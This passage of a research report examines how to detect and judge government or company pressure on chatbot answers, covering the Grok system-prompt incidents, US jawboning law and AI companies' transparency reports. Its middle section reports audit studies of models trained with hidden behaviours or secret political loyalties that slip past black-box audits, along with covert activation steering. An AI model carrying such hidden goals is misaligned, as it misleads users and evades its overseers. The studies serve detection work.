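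xAI confirmed that these instructions were real, which matters because a chatbot can invent instructions when asked for them. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin wrote that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone. Babuschkin also wrote that xAI removed the line once users pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved. xAI did not name the employee, and no outsider has verified Babuschkin's account of who made the change or why.

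Removing the line did not fully restore the old answers. In tests that April, Grok still avoided criticizing Musk and Trump as it had before, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed (*The Decoder's xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, 2025). xAI may have retrained the model or adjusted its output in some other way. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about such controls.

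The second incident was much more obvious. On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt early that morning. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the edit had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised stricter reviews and a 24-hour monitoring team.

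xAI also began publishing on GitHub the prompts for its Grok assistant and its bot on X. But it did not reveal who had made the edit, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Grok described an instruction to accept the story as real, but its own description is weak evidence. The next day Grok also questioned the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, possibly as a side effect of the same edit.

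In July xAI told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate. Fortune (2025) reported that it was unclear whether Musk was behind the changes. After Grok posted antisemitic messages that month, xAI blamed an update that included a line about being "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison could not find that line in the published prompt history. xAI had promised openness but was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, so the public record was incomplete. Anyone who tested only the published prompts would have missed the instruction that xAI blamed.

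The evidence of Musk's influence is stronger in another case. After Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". The answer then changed to "low fertility rates", a concern of his, according to WUSF (2025), a Florida public radio station. The evidence here includes both the timing of the change and a public statement of intent from someone who could order it. However, Musk owned xAI, so this was the company's own policy rather than covert pressure from outside. None of the Grok incidents has produced evidence of a request from an outside party.

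The first two incidents were also unusually easy to investigate because Grok would print its instructions and the May edit caused absurd replies. A carefully written instruction that affected only a few relevant answers might have lasted much longer.

### What inspection with internal access adds

Researchers test inspection methods by training a hidden behavior into a model and asking auditors to find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior.

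With ordinary chat alone, one of the ten guesses was right in about a third of the runs. The best tool, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to well over half. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped on some models but did worse overall than the best tools that only sent prompts. Results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behavior into the model. On the hardest models, most tools did worse than ordinary chat.

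One of the hidden behaviors was skepticism about AI regulation. On an easier model, the agent found it in only one of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model. With a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words, the agent found it in nearly all runs. It did slightly better with two tools that only sent prompts, so internal access helped but wasn't necessary.

Access to training data may matter more. In an earlier exercise, four human teams looked for a model's hidden objective. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the three teams that found it had the model's weights and training data, while the team that could only ask the model questions failed. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, report a similar pattern for a hidden loyalty to one politician. Auditors who could only query the models found nothing unless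 they already knew whom the loyalty favored, and even then they usually missed it. A language model that read samples of the training data did flag planted examples, but less reliably as they became rarer.

This probably understates how well black-box auditing can detect covert pressure. The hidden loyalty appeared only in very narrow circumstances, but someone who wants to change what the public hears about an election has to affect answers that many people receive, and an auditor can ask the same questions those people ask.

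Internal access can also help when nobody knows which subject to examine. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a reference model to imitate a suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. On Qwen2.5, an open Chinese model, prompts about politically sensitive subjects ranked above chance on both measures, but much more clearly on one. An investigator with a company's cooperation could use last month's version of its model as the reference, and the largest differences would suggest which topics to check first.

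These methods examine the model, so they may miss changes made while it answers. A company can steer a model by adding a pattern of numbers to its internal activity, without altering its weights or prompt. *Steering Awareness (2025)* describes models trained to detect this. The best model detected more than 90% of interventions involving concepts that were new to it, with no false alarms in control tests without steering. But detecting the steering did not help the models resist it, and on one test the trained models were easier to steer than before. An outside auditor could not rely on this method, because the company would have to train the model to report the steering.

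Camargo proposes that the computers running a chatbot produce signed proof of which model, filters and settings were active, and that a tamper-evident log record each change. An investigator could then establish what changed and when. The log would not show whether an official had asked for the change, so the investigator would still need the company's messages and testimony from witnesses.

### What a political coincidence is worth

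Bayes' rule shows how much a matching political event should change an investigator's mind. Suppose that outside pressure causes 5 percent of the shifts that a monitoring system flags. A matching event accompanies 60 percent of those shifts and 15 percent of the rest. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. In 2,000 flagged shifts there would be:

| Cause | Matching event | No matching event | Total |
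|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Anything else | 285 | 1,615 | 1,900 |
| Total | 345 | 1,655 | 2,000 |

Of the 345 shifts with a matching event, pressure caused 60, or about 17 percent. Shifts caused by pressure are four times as likely to have a matching event as other shifts, but there are so many other shifts that they still account for most of the matches. Without a matching event, the probability that pressure caused a shift falls to about 2 percent.

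The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence under pressure ÷ chance of it otherwise)

Here that is (5 ÷ 95) × (60 ÷ 15) = 4 ÷ 19, or 4 chances in 23.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. A match raises the probability to only 4 percent if pressure causes 1 percent of flagged shifts, but to 50 percent if it causes 20 percent. A loose definition of a match also weakens the evidence. If the investigator accepts any related event within a month, perhaps 80 percent of pressured shifts and 60 percent of the others would have a match, which would raise the probability from 5 percent to only about 7 percent.

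Further evidence multiplies the odds again if it is independent of what came before. If a change confined to one subject is three times as likely under pressure as without it, finding such a change raises the probability of pressure from 17 to 39 percent. A written request that matches the change might be a hundred times as likely to exist if pressure was the cause. Combined with the timing alone, it would raise the probability to about 95 percent.

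### Ranking the evidence

The table runs from the weakest evidence that pressure caused a change to the strongest:

| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| A political event at about the same time | All six explanations |
| A change on one subject at one company, with steady controls | Company policy and anticipation |
| A change traced to one part of the chatbot, for example by replaying old prompts | Who wanted the change, and why |
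| A company record of a deliberate edit | Whether anyone outside asked for it |
| A statement by the company or an official that pressure caused the change | Whether the speaker has a reason to mislead |
| A documented request | Whether the company acted on it |
| A documented request and a change record that match in subject and date | Whether the company would have made the change anyway |

The order is approximate, since a sworn statement by an engineer who made the edit could be worth more than a vague email from an official. The February Grok incident reached the fourth row because xAI confirmed the instruction and its removal. The Israel episode has not clearly passed the first row. The abortion episode has better evidence of a real change, but not of its cause.

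Even when a request matches a recorded change, investigators still need to check what the company intended before the request arrived. The most convincing sequence would be a dated internal decision to keep an answer, followed by a request and then an edit that removed the answer, similar to Apple's reversal on the Eyes Up app.

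## Judging whether government pressure was unlawful

Even if a government request is proven to have changed a chatbot's answers, the request may have been legal. In the United States, its legality depends mainly on the First Amendment, which bars the government from restricting speech. Officials may criticize a company and try to persuade it to change what it publishes, but they may not use threats or promised benefits to get censorship that the First Amendment bars them from ordering. A company that changes its chatbot on its own initiative, or to please an advertiser, does not violate the First Amendment, though it may violate consumer protection law.

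### *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*

The rule dates from *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from harmful reading. It sent distributors notices on official stationery listing books it considered unsuitable for readers under 18. The commission thanked the distributors in advance for their cooperation, reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions for obscenity, and sent copies of the lists to local police. One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Son, received at least 35 notices. A police officer usually visited soon after each notice to ask what the firm had done about it, and the firm stopped selling the listed books.

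The commission had no power to ban a book or punish anyone, and Rhode Island argued that it only gave advice. The Supreme Court disagreed, 8–1. The distributor had complied because it feared prosecution, so the state was suppressing books without having to prove in court that they were obscene. The justices still allowed law enforcement officers to consult a distributor privately if they genuinely wanted to help it obey the law.

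In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the official had much more power. Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator, which was investigating insurance sold through the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun rights group. According to the NRA, she met executives of the insurer Lloyd's after a school shooting in 2018 and offered to overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She also published letters urging banks and insurers to consider whether dealing with the NRA could harm their reputations. Lloyd's and others cut ties with the NRA.

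The justices ruled unanimously that the NRA could sue. They assumed that its allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and asked whether a reasonable person would have understood Vullo's conduct as a threat meant to punish or suppress the NRA's speech. They considered her power over the insurers, what she said, and how the insurers reacted. Some of the insurance was illegal, but this did not protect her, because an official might use even a legitimate investigation as leverage to suppress speech.

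The NRA's victory had limited practical value. In July 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from paying damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018. This kind of immunity does not prevent a court from ordering an official to stop.

Many government requests to chatbot companies would be lawful under these cases. An election official may ask a company to correct a wrong polling date, even in an angry phone call. The official may also warn the company about speech that the government can lawfully punish, such as a fraudulent advertisement. But an official who offers to drop an unrelated investigation if a chatbot stops criticizing the governor would be doing much what the NRA accused Vullo of doing.

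### Intent and force

It is often hard to tell whether a government request carried a threat. Genevieve Lakier, in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (2026), finds that lower courts have used two different tests. An intent test asks whether officials meant to use their informal power to get around the First Amendment. A force test asks whether they applied enough pressure to take the decision away from the company. Lakier quotes the federal appeals court for the western states, which looked for threats that "overwhelm the private party".

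The tests can give opposite results. Suppose an official privately tells a chatbot company, "Take out that answer or I'll have your licence reviewed," and the company refuses. The official clearly tried to censor the answer, so the threat would probably be a violation under the intent test. It might not be under the force test, because the company kept control of its decision.

Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that *Vullo* supports the intent test. On her reading, officials may never try to evade the First Amendment with threats or promises, however small the threat and whether or not it works. She thinks the force test doesn't account for how little pressure can make a company give in.

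Her reading fits the purpose of the rule, but *Vullo* did not settle the matter as firmly as she would like. She acknowledges that the justices focused on the facts and did not expressly reject the lower courts' other test. Because the case involved a powerful regulator and insurers who gave in, the justices did not have to rule on a weak or failed threat. They also considered how a reasonable person would understand the official's conduct, which is different from what the official privately intended. A lower court could follow *Vullo* and still give a lot of weight to force.

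There is also a good case for letting officials speak forcefully. Lakier cites Daphne Keller, a specialist in internet law, who argues that voters elect politicians to promote particular policies and that it would be perverse for politicians to lose the right to argue for those policies once they win office. A few large companies have great influence over public debate, and officials may be among the only people they listen to. If every angry message from an official could lead to a lawsuit, officials might stop telling companies about real errors.

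This is a strong argument for allowing harsh criticism but a much weaker one for allowing threats. An official can call a chatbot's answer disgraceful without mentioning a licence. Cases are harder to judge when an official's criticism sounds threatening only because everyone knows what powers they have. In those cases, an investigator should record what the official said, what powers they had over the company, whether anyone mentioned consequences, and how the company's staff understood the message at the time.

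### *Murthy* and the problem of proof

Someone who sues must also have standing, which means showing an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users said that federal officials had pressed platforms to suppress their posts, but they failed to show standing. They wanted an order to stop this from happening again, so they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict at least one of them in response to a federal official's actions.

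In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), six Supreme Court justices found that the plaintiffs had not shown standing to sue over government pressure on social media platforms. Because the platforms had often used their own judgment, the plaintiffs needed to link particular officials to particular restrictions, not just show a general campaign of pressure and a deleted post. One plaintiff, the health activist Jill Hines, came closest, but Facebook had begun restricting her before many of the contacts she complained about. The pressure had also died down by the time the plaintiffs sued, which made future harm less likely. The three dissenting justices would have let Hines sue.

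The justices did not decide whether the officials had broken the law. After the case returned to the lower courts, the plaintiffs tried to gather more evidence that they had standing. The consent decree of March 2026 ended the case without a final ruling on whether officials had coerced the platforms. By then the Trump administration was handling the defense and had condemned its predecessor's conduct, so readers can infer little from the settlement about the strength of the plaintiffs' evidence.

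Plaintiffs can still win such cases after *Murthy*. The creators of the Chicago Facebook group and the Eyes Up app got their injunction by citing the timing of the removals and the officials' own statements.

A chatbot user would find it much harder to show this kind of link. Suppose a chatbot refuses 20 percent of election questions before an official calls the company and 60 percent afterward. A user who gets a refusal cannot know whether the chatbot would have refused anyway. On average, a third of the refusals (20 of every 60) would have happened without the change.

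The user must also show that the official caused the change. In the earlier invented example for Bayes' rule, a matching political event and a change confined to one subject raised the probability of pressure to 39 percent. The chance that the official caused this refusal would then be 0.39 × 2/3, or about 26 percent. A written request that matched the change and its timing would raise the probability of pressure to 95 percent, and the chance that the official caused the refusal to 0.95 × 2/3, or about 63 percent. Courts don't calculate standing this way, but the example shows why the company's records matter more than additional answers from the chatbot.

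A chatbot user has one advantage over the plaintiffs in *Murthy*. If the altered answers persist, the user can show continuing harm by asking again, whereas a social media user whose post disappeared two years ago can't easily show it.

The people affected by a changed answer would have different claims:

| Possible plaintiff | Injury | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| User | Did not receive information they asked for | Linking the official to the answer, and the limits on suing as a listener |
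| Person or group described | Disappeared from the answer, or got a worse description | The answer is usually somebody else's speech |
| Owner of a website blocked from retrieval | Fewer people can find the owner's own speech | Finding out that it happened |
| Developer | Changed its own product under threat | Willingness to sue |

To sue, users would have to rely on their right to receive information. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* made a version of this argument, which the majority called "startlingly broad" because it would have let almost any social media user sue over the removal of someone else's post. A listener needs a specific connection to the silenced speaker. A user who got an altered chatbot reply has a closer connection than someone who might have seen a deleted post, but no Supreme Court decision establishes that this is enough.

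A person described in a chatbot's answer has a stronger claim if the official wanted to punish that person's own speech. The NRA could sue even though Vullo pressured insurers, not the NRA itself, because she allegedly did so to punish its advocacy. By the same reasoning, a journalist might have a case if an official threatened a chatbot company until it stopped citing the journalist's articles. A politician who dislikes how a chatbot describes their voting record would have a much weaker case.

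The developer has the strongest claim, because it received the request and knows what it changed. But it may not want to sue a government that can investigate it or cancel its contracts. In *Bantam Books* the publishers sued rather than the distributor, and in *Vullo* the NRA sued rather than the insurers. A chatbot's answer often has no separate author who could sue in the developer's place.

### Chatbot answers as protected speech

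These claims also depend on whether a chatbot's answers count as speech under the First Amendment, which the Supreme Court has not decided. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expression. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined that opinion but asked whether the choices would still be expression if a company left them to an AI system, since a human might not have made the relevant judgment.

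A federal judge in Florida addressed the question more directly in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit by a mother whose son had died by suicide after using a companion chatbot. The judge was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties later settled, so the case gives other courts little guidance.

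The best argument against treating chatbot answers as protected speech, made by the law professor Peter Salib in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), is that nobody at the company writes the answers or knows what they will contain. But companies make deliberate choices about political answers, for example when they train a model to present both sides or write a system prompt about elections. An official who demands a change to that training or prompt is asking people to change a decision about expression. Users also have an interest in receiving the answers and using them to write their own speeches, articles and letters.

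Courts will probably protect most political answers on one of these grounds. If they rely on users' rights, the government would be restricted even where a company never expressed a view. Some rules about chatbots would still be constitutional, since courts already allow laws against fraud and defamation.

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to force people to speak. In 1943 the Supreme Court ruled that public schools could not make children salute the flag, and in 1974 it struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticized. An official who cannot order a chatbot company to add praise for a president should not be able to threaten the company into adding it.

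Courts have had little occasion to apply that reasoning to informal pressure. Lakier notes that the case law generally assumes officials want to suppress speech, although critics have also accused them of pressing platforms to keep speech up. For chatbots the distinction is often artificial. If a company moves a president from last place to third in a ranking, it has removed one opinion and added another. The distinction matters more for who can sue. A developer can complain that an official forced it to speak, while a user who receives an extra paragraph may struggle to show any loss. (Courts are more willing to allow rules that make companies disclose plain facts about their products, an exception that matters for the design of disclosure rules.)

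### The Missouri letters, step by step

No court has ruled on Andrew Bailey's July 2025 letters about chatbots that ranked Donald Trump last on antisemitism. An investigator could work through them in this order:

1. **Could Missouri have ordered a different ranking?** Almost certainly not, if the rankings are protected. How presidents compare on antisemitism is a political judgment, and a state cannot prescribe the correct one. Missouri can act against false advertising, so Bailey had a more legitimate interest in whether the companies had advertised their chatbots as neutral.
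2. **Did he have power over the companies?** Yes. An attorney general can investigate and sue under state consumer protection law. He could not remove the federal protection he mentioned, but a company might still worry that he would persuade a court or Congress to narrow it.
3. **Would a reasonable company have seen a threat?** Probably. Bailey asked for "voluntary compliance", but he also accused the companies of deception and demanded a large number of documents. The Rhode Island commission had used polite language too.
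4. **Was he trying to change the answers?** The evidence points that way. He complained about particular rankings, called them censorship of Trump in his press release, and did not write to xAI. But he never asked for a new ranking, and he could say that he only wanted to know whether the advertising was honest.
5. **Did the companies change anything?** Nobody outside them knows. This matters little under the intent test, but a court using the force test could treat the lack of any visible change as evidence that the companies remained free to decide.

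On this evidence, the letters look unlawful under Lakier's reading of *Vullo* but could be lawful under the force test. Bailey's best defense would be evidence that he had investigated other companies for similar advertising claims when he had no political interest in the content of their products.

The companies could also have argued that the investigation itself was retaliation. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the Texas attorney general's demand for documents from a media watchdog, because he had probably made it in response to the group's reporting. A company could make this argument without proving that it had changed any answers, but it would have to show that it had spoken, and it is unsettled whether chatbot output counts as its speech.

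### The government as a customer

The federal order on "woke AI" calls for a different analysis because agencies are buying a product. An agency may decide what its own tools should do, just as it may decide what its pamphlets contain. If it wants a chatbot that summarizes benefit rules without political commentary, it can require that in the contract, and a company that dislikes the condition can decline to bid.

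A government agency may also complain as a customer, and its supplier may respond. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency and other companies to make the model suitable for the agency's work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). An official had asked for different answers and got them, but those answers went to the agency's own staff.

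The government has less freedom when it uses a contract to control what a company tells other people. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court considered a law that required groups receiving money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that the government could decide what its money paid for but could not make the groups adopt its view as their own, because that would affect what they said outside the program.

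Under that distinction, the text of the purchasing order is easier to defend than some of the ways officials could use it. The order covers models that agencies buy. It doesn't require a company to change its consumer chatbot, and a company that does so to save money has made a business decision. But if a procurement officer privately told the company to fix the consumer version or lose the contract, the officer would be using federal money to control speech to the public. That would closely resemble the NRA's allegations about Lloyd's.

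The order is more vulnerable to legal challenge because it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion. The government may choose its own message, but courts are suspicious when it withholds benefits to punish a viewpoint. A losing bidder would have a stronger case if the agency rejected it for its public chatbot or its executives' opinions than if its product failed a test for the agency's own use.

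The evidence needed also differs from that in the Missouri case. Bailey's letters are public, but the unlawful part of a purchasing dispute might be in an agency's complaint, a phone call or a marked-up contract. An investigator should find out which version of the model the official wanted to change. A request to change the version for federal employees is probably ordinary purchasing, but the same request about the public version may be unlawful.

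### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most important test of these limits so far began in fall 2025, when the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These bans were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

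On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He warned that if it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use an emergency production law to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company.

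Anthropic sued, arguing that the government was punishing it for its public position on AI safety. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled in its favor. A company making this kind of retaliation claim must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response.

Lin found that Anthropic had shown all three. Its public statements concerned the government's use of AI, so they were protected even though they arose from contract talks. She cited *Vullo* in rejecting the government's argument that a business dispute could not involve speech. The penalties threatened to cost Anthropic billions of dollars in 2026. The best evidence of motive was what officials had said: Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and in its memo justifying the designation,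 the Pentagon complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without those statements, and Lin found that it had not proved this. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years, during which it gave the company a high-level security clearance and praised its product. Nobody in the record called Anthropic a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. After the designation, a Pentagon official told the company that a deal was "very close".

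The judge did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude. Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but banning contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic went far beyond that.

Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a different procurement law, and Anthropic had to challenge that exclusion in Washington. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld it 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech. But it found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion.

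The two courts mainly disagree about the government's motive. Lin reviewed a designation under one law and the public orders of February 27, which officials had filled with complaints about Anthropic's attitude. The appeals court reviewed only the separate exclusion and deferred more to the Pentagon on national security. Lin's account better explains the timing and breadth of the penalties. The appeals court's explanation is more plausible for the narrower decision to stop using Claude, since Anthropic had refused a contract term the Pentagon asked for.

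Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent concerned the procurement law rather than the First Amendment. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, reports in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority held that a company could be a supply chain risk even without hostile intentions. Henderson thought Congress had meant the law for saboteurs, not for a company that openly enforced its contract. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

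Neither ruling is necessarily final. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On November 20 Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to hear it, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026)). Lin's ruling was still in effect when the appeals court ruled (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)).

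The dispute offers only indirect guidance about pressure on a chatbot's answers. Neither court ruled that Claude's output is protected speech. Anthropic won in California because of its leaders' public statements, and Lin declined to decide whether the government had discriminated against the company's viewpoint. If the appeals court's reasoning stands, an agency that wanted different political answers might require them in a contract and describe any penalty as a response to the company's refusal. A court would then have to decide whether the requirement served the agency's own use of the model or was a way to control what the public hears, a question neither court had to consider here.

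The case also shows what an investigator can learn when a company challenges government pressure in court. Lin had emails, draft contract terms, an undisputed account of the February meeting and the Pentagon's memo. A company that quietly accepted Hegseth's terms would have had no reason to give a court any of these.

### International human rights law

Most chatbot users live outside the United States. A widely accepted international standard is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information. A government may restrict this freedom only through a clear, public law, for a permitted purpose such as protecting national security or the rights of others, and only as far as necessary.

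The treaty allows more restrictions than the First Amendment on some subjects, so a country may be able to justify a narrow law against hate speech that an American court would strike down. But the treaty is stricter about secrecy. A secret instruction to suppress an answer fails its first requirement if no law authorizes the instruction, whereas an American plaintiff usually has to prove a threat or a promised benefit. In a 2018 report, David Kaye, the UN's expert on freedom of expression, recommended that governments seek to restrict online content only through an order from an independent court.

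China's rule on "core socialist values" is probably too vague to meet the treaty's requirement that laws be understandable. China has signed the treaty but not ratified it, so it has not accepted the full obligations. India, the United Kingdom and the United States have ratified it, but the United States declared that people could not rely on it directly in American courts.

The treaty explicitly protects the right to receive information, which helps chatbot users because they do not have to show that they or the developer wrote the answer. They still need evidence that a government intervened, and an agency can defeat a claim under either system by keeping its requests secret.

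## What companies and governments disclose now

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI publish no figure that is clearly a count of government requests to change a chatbot's answers. An investigator can get several related records, but each answers a narrower question:

| Record | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| User-data report | How often did governments ask for information about users? | Requests to change answers |
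| EU transparency report | Did an EU country's authorities issue a binding order? | Informal requests |
| Removal-request report | Which posts, links or accounts did governments want removed? | Usually, anything a chatbot wrote |
| Reply to a freedom of information request | What does this agency say it has on file? | Unrecorded contacts and other agencies |
| System prompt | What standing instructions has the company published? | Filters, training, and who wanted the instructions |
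| Behavior specification | How does the company say its model should behave? | Whether the model does |
| Release notes | When did the company announce a change? | Changes it did not announce |

### Requests for data and requests to change answers

Most of the published figures concern government requests for user data. Companies call requests for a user's prompts and the chatbot's responses "content requests", and requests for a name, an email address or other account details "non-content requests". The term "content request" is easy to misread as a request to change content.

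The latest figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page and from the half-yearly reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish:

| Requests received | OpenAI, July–Dec 2025 | OpenAI, Jan–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 620 | 20 |
| Content | 75 | 146 | 2 |
| Emergency | 10 | 28 | 0 |
| Total | 309 | 794 | 22 |

Anthropic also received seven requests to preserve data. OpenAI's total rose more than two and a half times in six months, but it does not measure pressure on ChatGPT's answers. It would include a request from police investigating a fraud, for example, but not one from a minister who wanted ChatGPT to stop mentioning a scandal. Anthropic's figures on government requests are older. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), last updated on July 23, gives the number of accounts Anthropic banned up to June 2026, but the newest government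 report it lists ends in December 2025.

Under OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026), a request to restrict content must be in writing, come from an official email address, and include a legal basis and enough detail to identify the content. The company then considers its own rules, the legal basis and the effect on users' human rights. OpenAI promises to tell users before giving their data to a government, unless the law forbids this or there are exceptional circumstances, but it only "reserve[s] the right" to notify them of demands to restrict content.

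Officials submit both content requests and user data requests to OpenAI through a portal called Kodex. OpenAI's instructions for Brazilian authorities describe one path for "Content Removal", another for "User Data", and a free-text box called "Quick Question" for general inquiries. OpenAI could therefore presumably count the content requests as easily as the data requests, but it publishes only the number of data requests. A request to describe a president more kindly fits neither path well because it doesn't identify a particular piece of content. It might arrive as a Quick Question or by telephone. An investigator who can obtain company records through a lawsuit should ask for all three kinds of submission.

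Companies sometimes disclose informal requests voluntarily. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners and said in a blog post that the US government had asked it to, according to Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026). That request concerned who could use the models, not what they told people, and it would not appear in any of the counts above.

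### Five companies compared

| Company | Government requests for user data | Requests to remove or restrict content | Are informal requests counted? | Are users told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 794 in Jan–June 2026 | Has a procedure, but publishes no general count | No | Usually, for data; at OpenAI's discretion, for content |
| Anthropic | 22 in July–Dec 2025 | No general count | No | Usually, for data |
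| Google | Reported separately | Counted for dozens of products, without a clear statement about Gemini | Partly | Google has said it shows a notice when it removes search results |
| Meta | Reported for Facebook, WhatsApp and others; Meta AI not named | Over 27 million restrictions in July–Dec 2025 on its social platforms | Partly | Usually, with the name of the authority |
| xAI | Appears to publish no report | Appears to publish no report; X, its social network, counts legal demands | No | No published commitment found |

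Google's report is the broadest. It counts court orders, government claims that content is illegal, and requests to check whether content breaks Google's own rules. Requests of this last kind need not involve a legal order, so they come closest to a count of jawboning. In one example, Australia's anti-scam center asked Google to investigate three ads, three Gmail accounts and two websites. Google acted against five of the eight under its own policies and asked for more information about the rest.

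In its report, Google names YouTube, Web Search and Blogger as the products governments ask about most and mentions dozens of others, but does not say whether Gemini is among them. If it is, investigators would still need to know what counts as an "item" in a chatbot, because the report is built around things like links, videos and accounts.

Meta's *Content Restrictions Based on Local Law* covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The number of restrictions it reports fell from over 35 million in the first half of 2025 to over 27 million in the second half, mainly because of fewer automatic blocks in Indonesia (Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026)). The totals count restrictions rather than requests, and they include responses to complaints from private parties. A post blocked in ten countries counts as ten restrictions.

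Meta also leaves out anything it removed for breaking its own rules, which could be a large omission. Automattic, which owns WordPress.com and Tumblr, reports in *Government takedown demands* that it received 171 government demands in the first half of 2025. It removed content for breaking its own policies in 85 percent of cases, and solely because of the demand in 4 percent. A report that left out policy removals would have missed about 19 of every 20 demands that led to a removal. Meta's proportions may be quite different. Its separate EU reports now include government requests to enforce its own rules, according to its update on the Oversight Board's recommendations.

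xAI has published a report on its users' own privacy requests under Californian law, which included 229,589 account data downloads in 2025. The definitions in X's *Information Requests* refer to accounts and posts. Grok answers people publicly on X, so a legal demand to withhold one of its posts there might be counted. A demand to change Grok's private answers probably would not be.

None of these records would show a request from an advertiser. Google reports separately on removal requests from private parties, but those reports would not include an advertiser's request for a better description of its mattress.

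### Zero orders in the European Union

OpenAI comes closest to reporting on government control of outputs in its filings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, which covers ChatGPT, states that the company received no orders from EU countries that year to act against illegal content or provide information.

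In this report, an "order" means a legally binding one under two articles of the Act. A phone call from a ministry or a letter asking for "voluntary" changes would not count. The count of zero orders also seems odd given that OpenAI received 309 requests for user data in the second half of 2025. Those requests may all have come from outside the EU, or some may have used a legal route that the two articles do not cover.

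The definitions could also hide pressure under another heading. OpenAI classes a moderation action as its "own initiative" if no order or formal notice came before it. If an official phoned the company without filing a notice, and OpenAI then blocked a website from ChatGPT's search results, the block would count as its own initiative. The label is therefore not evidence that nobody asked for the action.

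Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude's website and app, but it does cover web addresses that Anthropic directs its search provider to block. Anthropic gives child sexual abuse material as an example, and there is no sign that politics is involved. Still, this is one of the few disclosures about retrieval. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* also lists blocking search results among the company's possible actions. Neither description identifies the blocked sites.

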